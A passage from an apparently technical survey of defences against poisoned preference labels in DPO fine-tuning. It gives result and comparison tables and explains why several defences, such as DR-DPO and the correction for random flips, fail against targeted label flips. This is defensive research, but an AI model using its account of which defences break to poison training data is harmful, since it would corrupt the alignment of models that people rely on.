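| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Correction for random flips | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| DR-DPO | About 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

The correction was the best method against random flips and the worst against targeted ones, even though the researchers gave it the true share of flipped labels. Removing high-loss pairs failed in Wu and colleagues' tests because honest pairs have the high losses once a model has learned the attacker's labels. DR-DPO probably failed for the same reason. The loss in *When Human Preferences Flip* could also fail this way if it relies on the model's confidence to recognise flips.

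WDPO and KLDPO did best against targeted flips, but they were almost as far from the clean policy even without an attack. In this experiment, WDPO penalized distance from the starting weights, so part of its stability probably comes from learning less from all the labels. KLDPO gives more weight to pairs with a high loss, the opposite of DR-DPO. That may help when the high-loss pairs are clean, but would do harm when they are poisoned.

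### Comparison of the defences

The last column of the table covers only experiments. Trim-K and differential privacy also have proofs that hold against an attacker who knows the defence.

| Defence | Factor limited | Cost on clean data | Tested against an attacker who knows it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trim-K | Representation distance | Loses the honest pairs with the most leverage | No |
| Soft-Trim-K | Representation distance | The same kind of loss, but smaller | No |
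| Penalty on distance from the reference weights | Total movement of the weights | Learns less from honest labels | No |
| Mallows-type weights | Prediction error and position, separately | Slightly less precise; weakens unusual honest pairs | No |
| Per-example clipping | Length of the whole update | Biased if clipping is frequent; slow for large models | No |
| Differentially private training | Combined effect of any k records | Noise, plus the cost of any clipping | Yes, on small models without preference data and not with DP-SGD |
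| Label smoothing | Size of reward gaps, and every flip shift equally | Smaller reward gaps | No |
| Correction for random flips | None; corrects the average effect of random flips | None if the assumed share of wrong labels is zero | No; chosen flips did more damage than under ordinary DPO |
| DR-DPO | Prediction error | Almost none in the one test | No; chosen flips did more damage than under ordinary DPO |
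| Flip probability for each pair | Prediction error | Weakens surprising honest labels | No |
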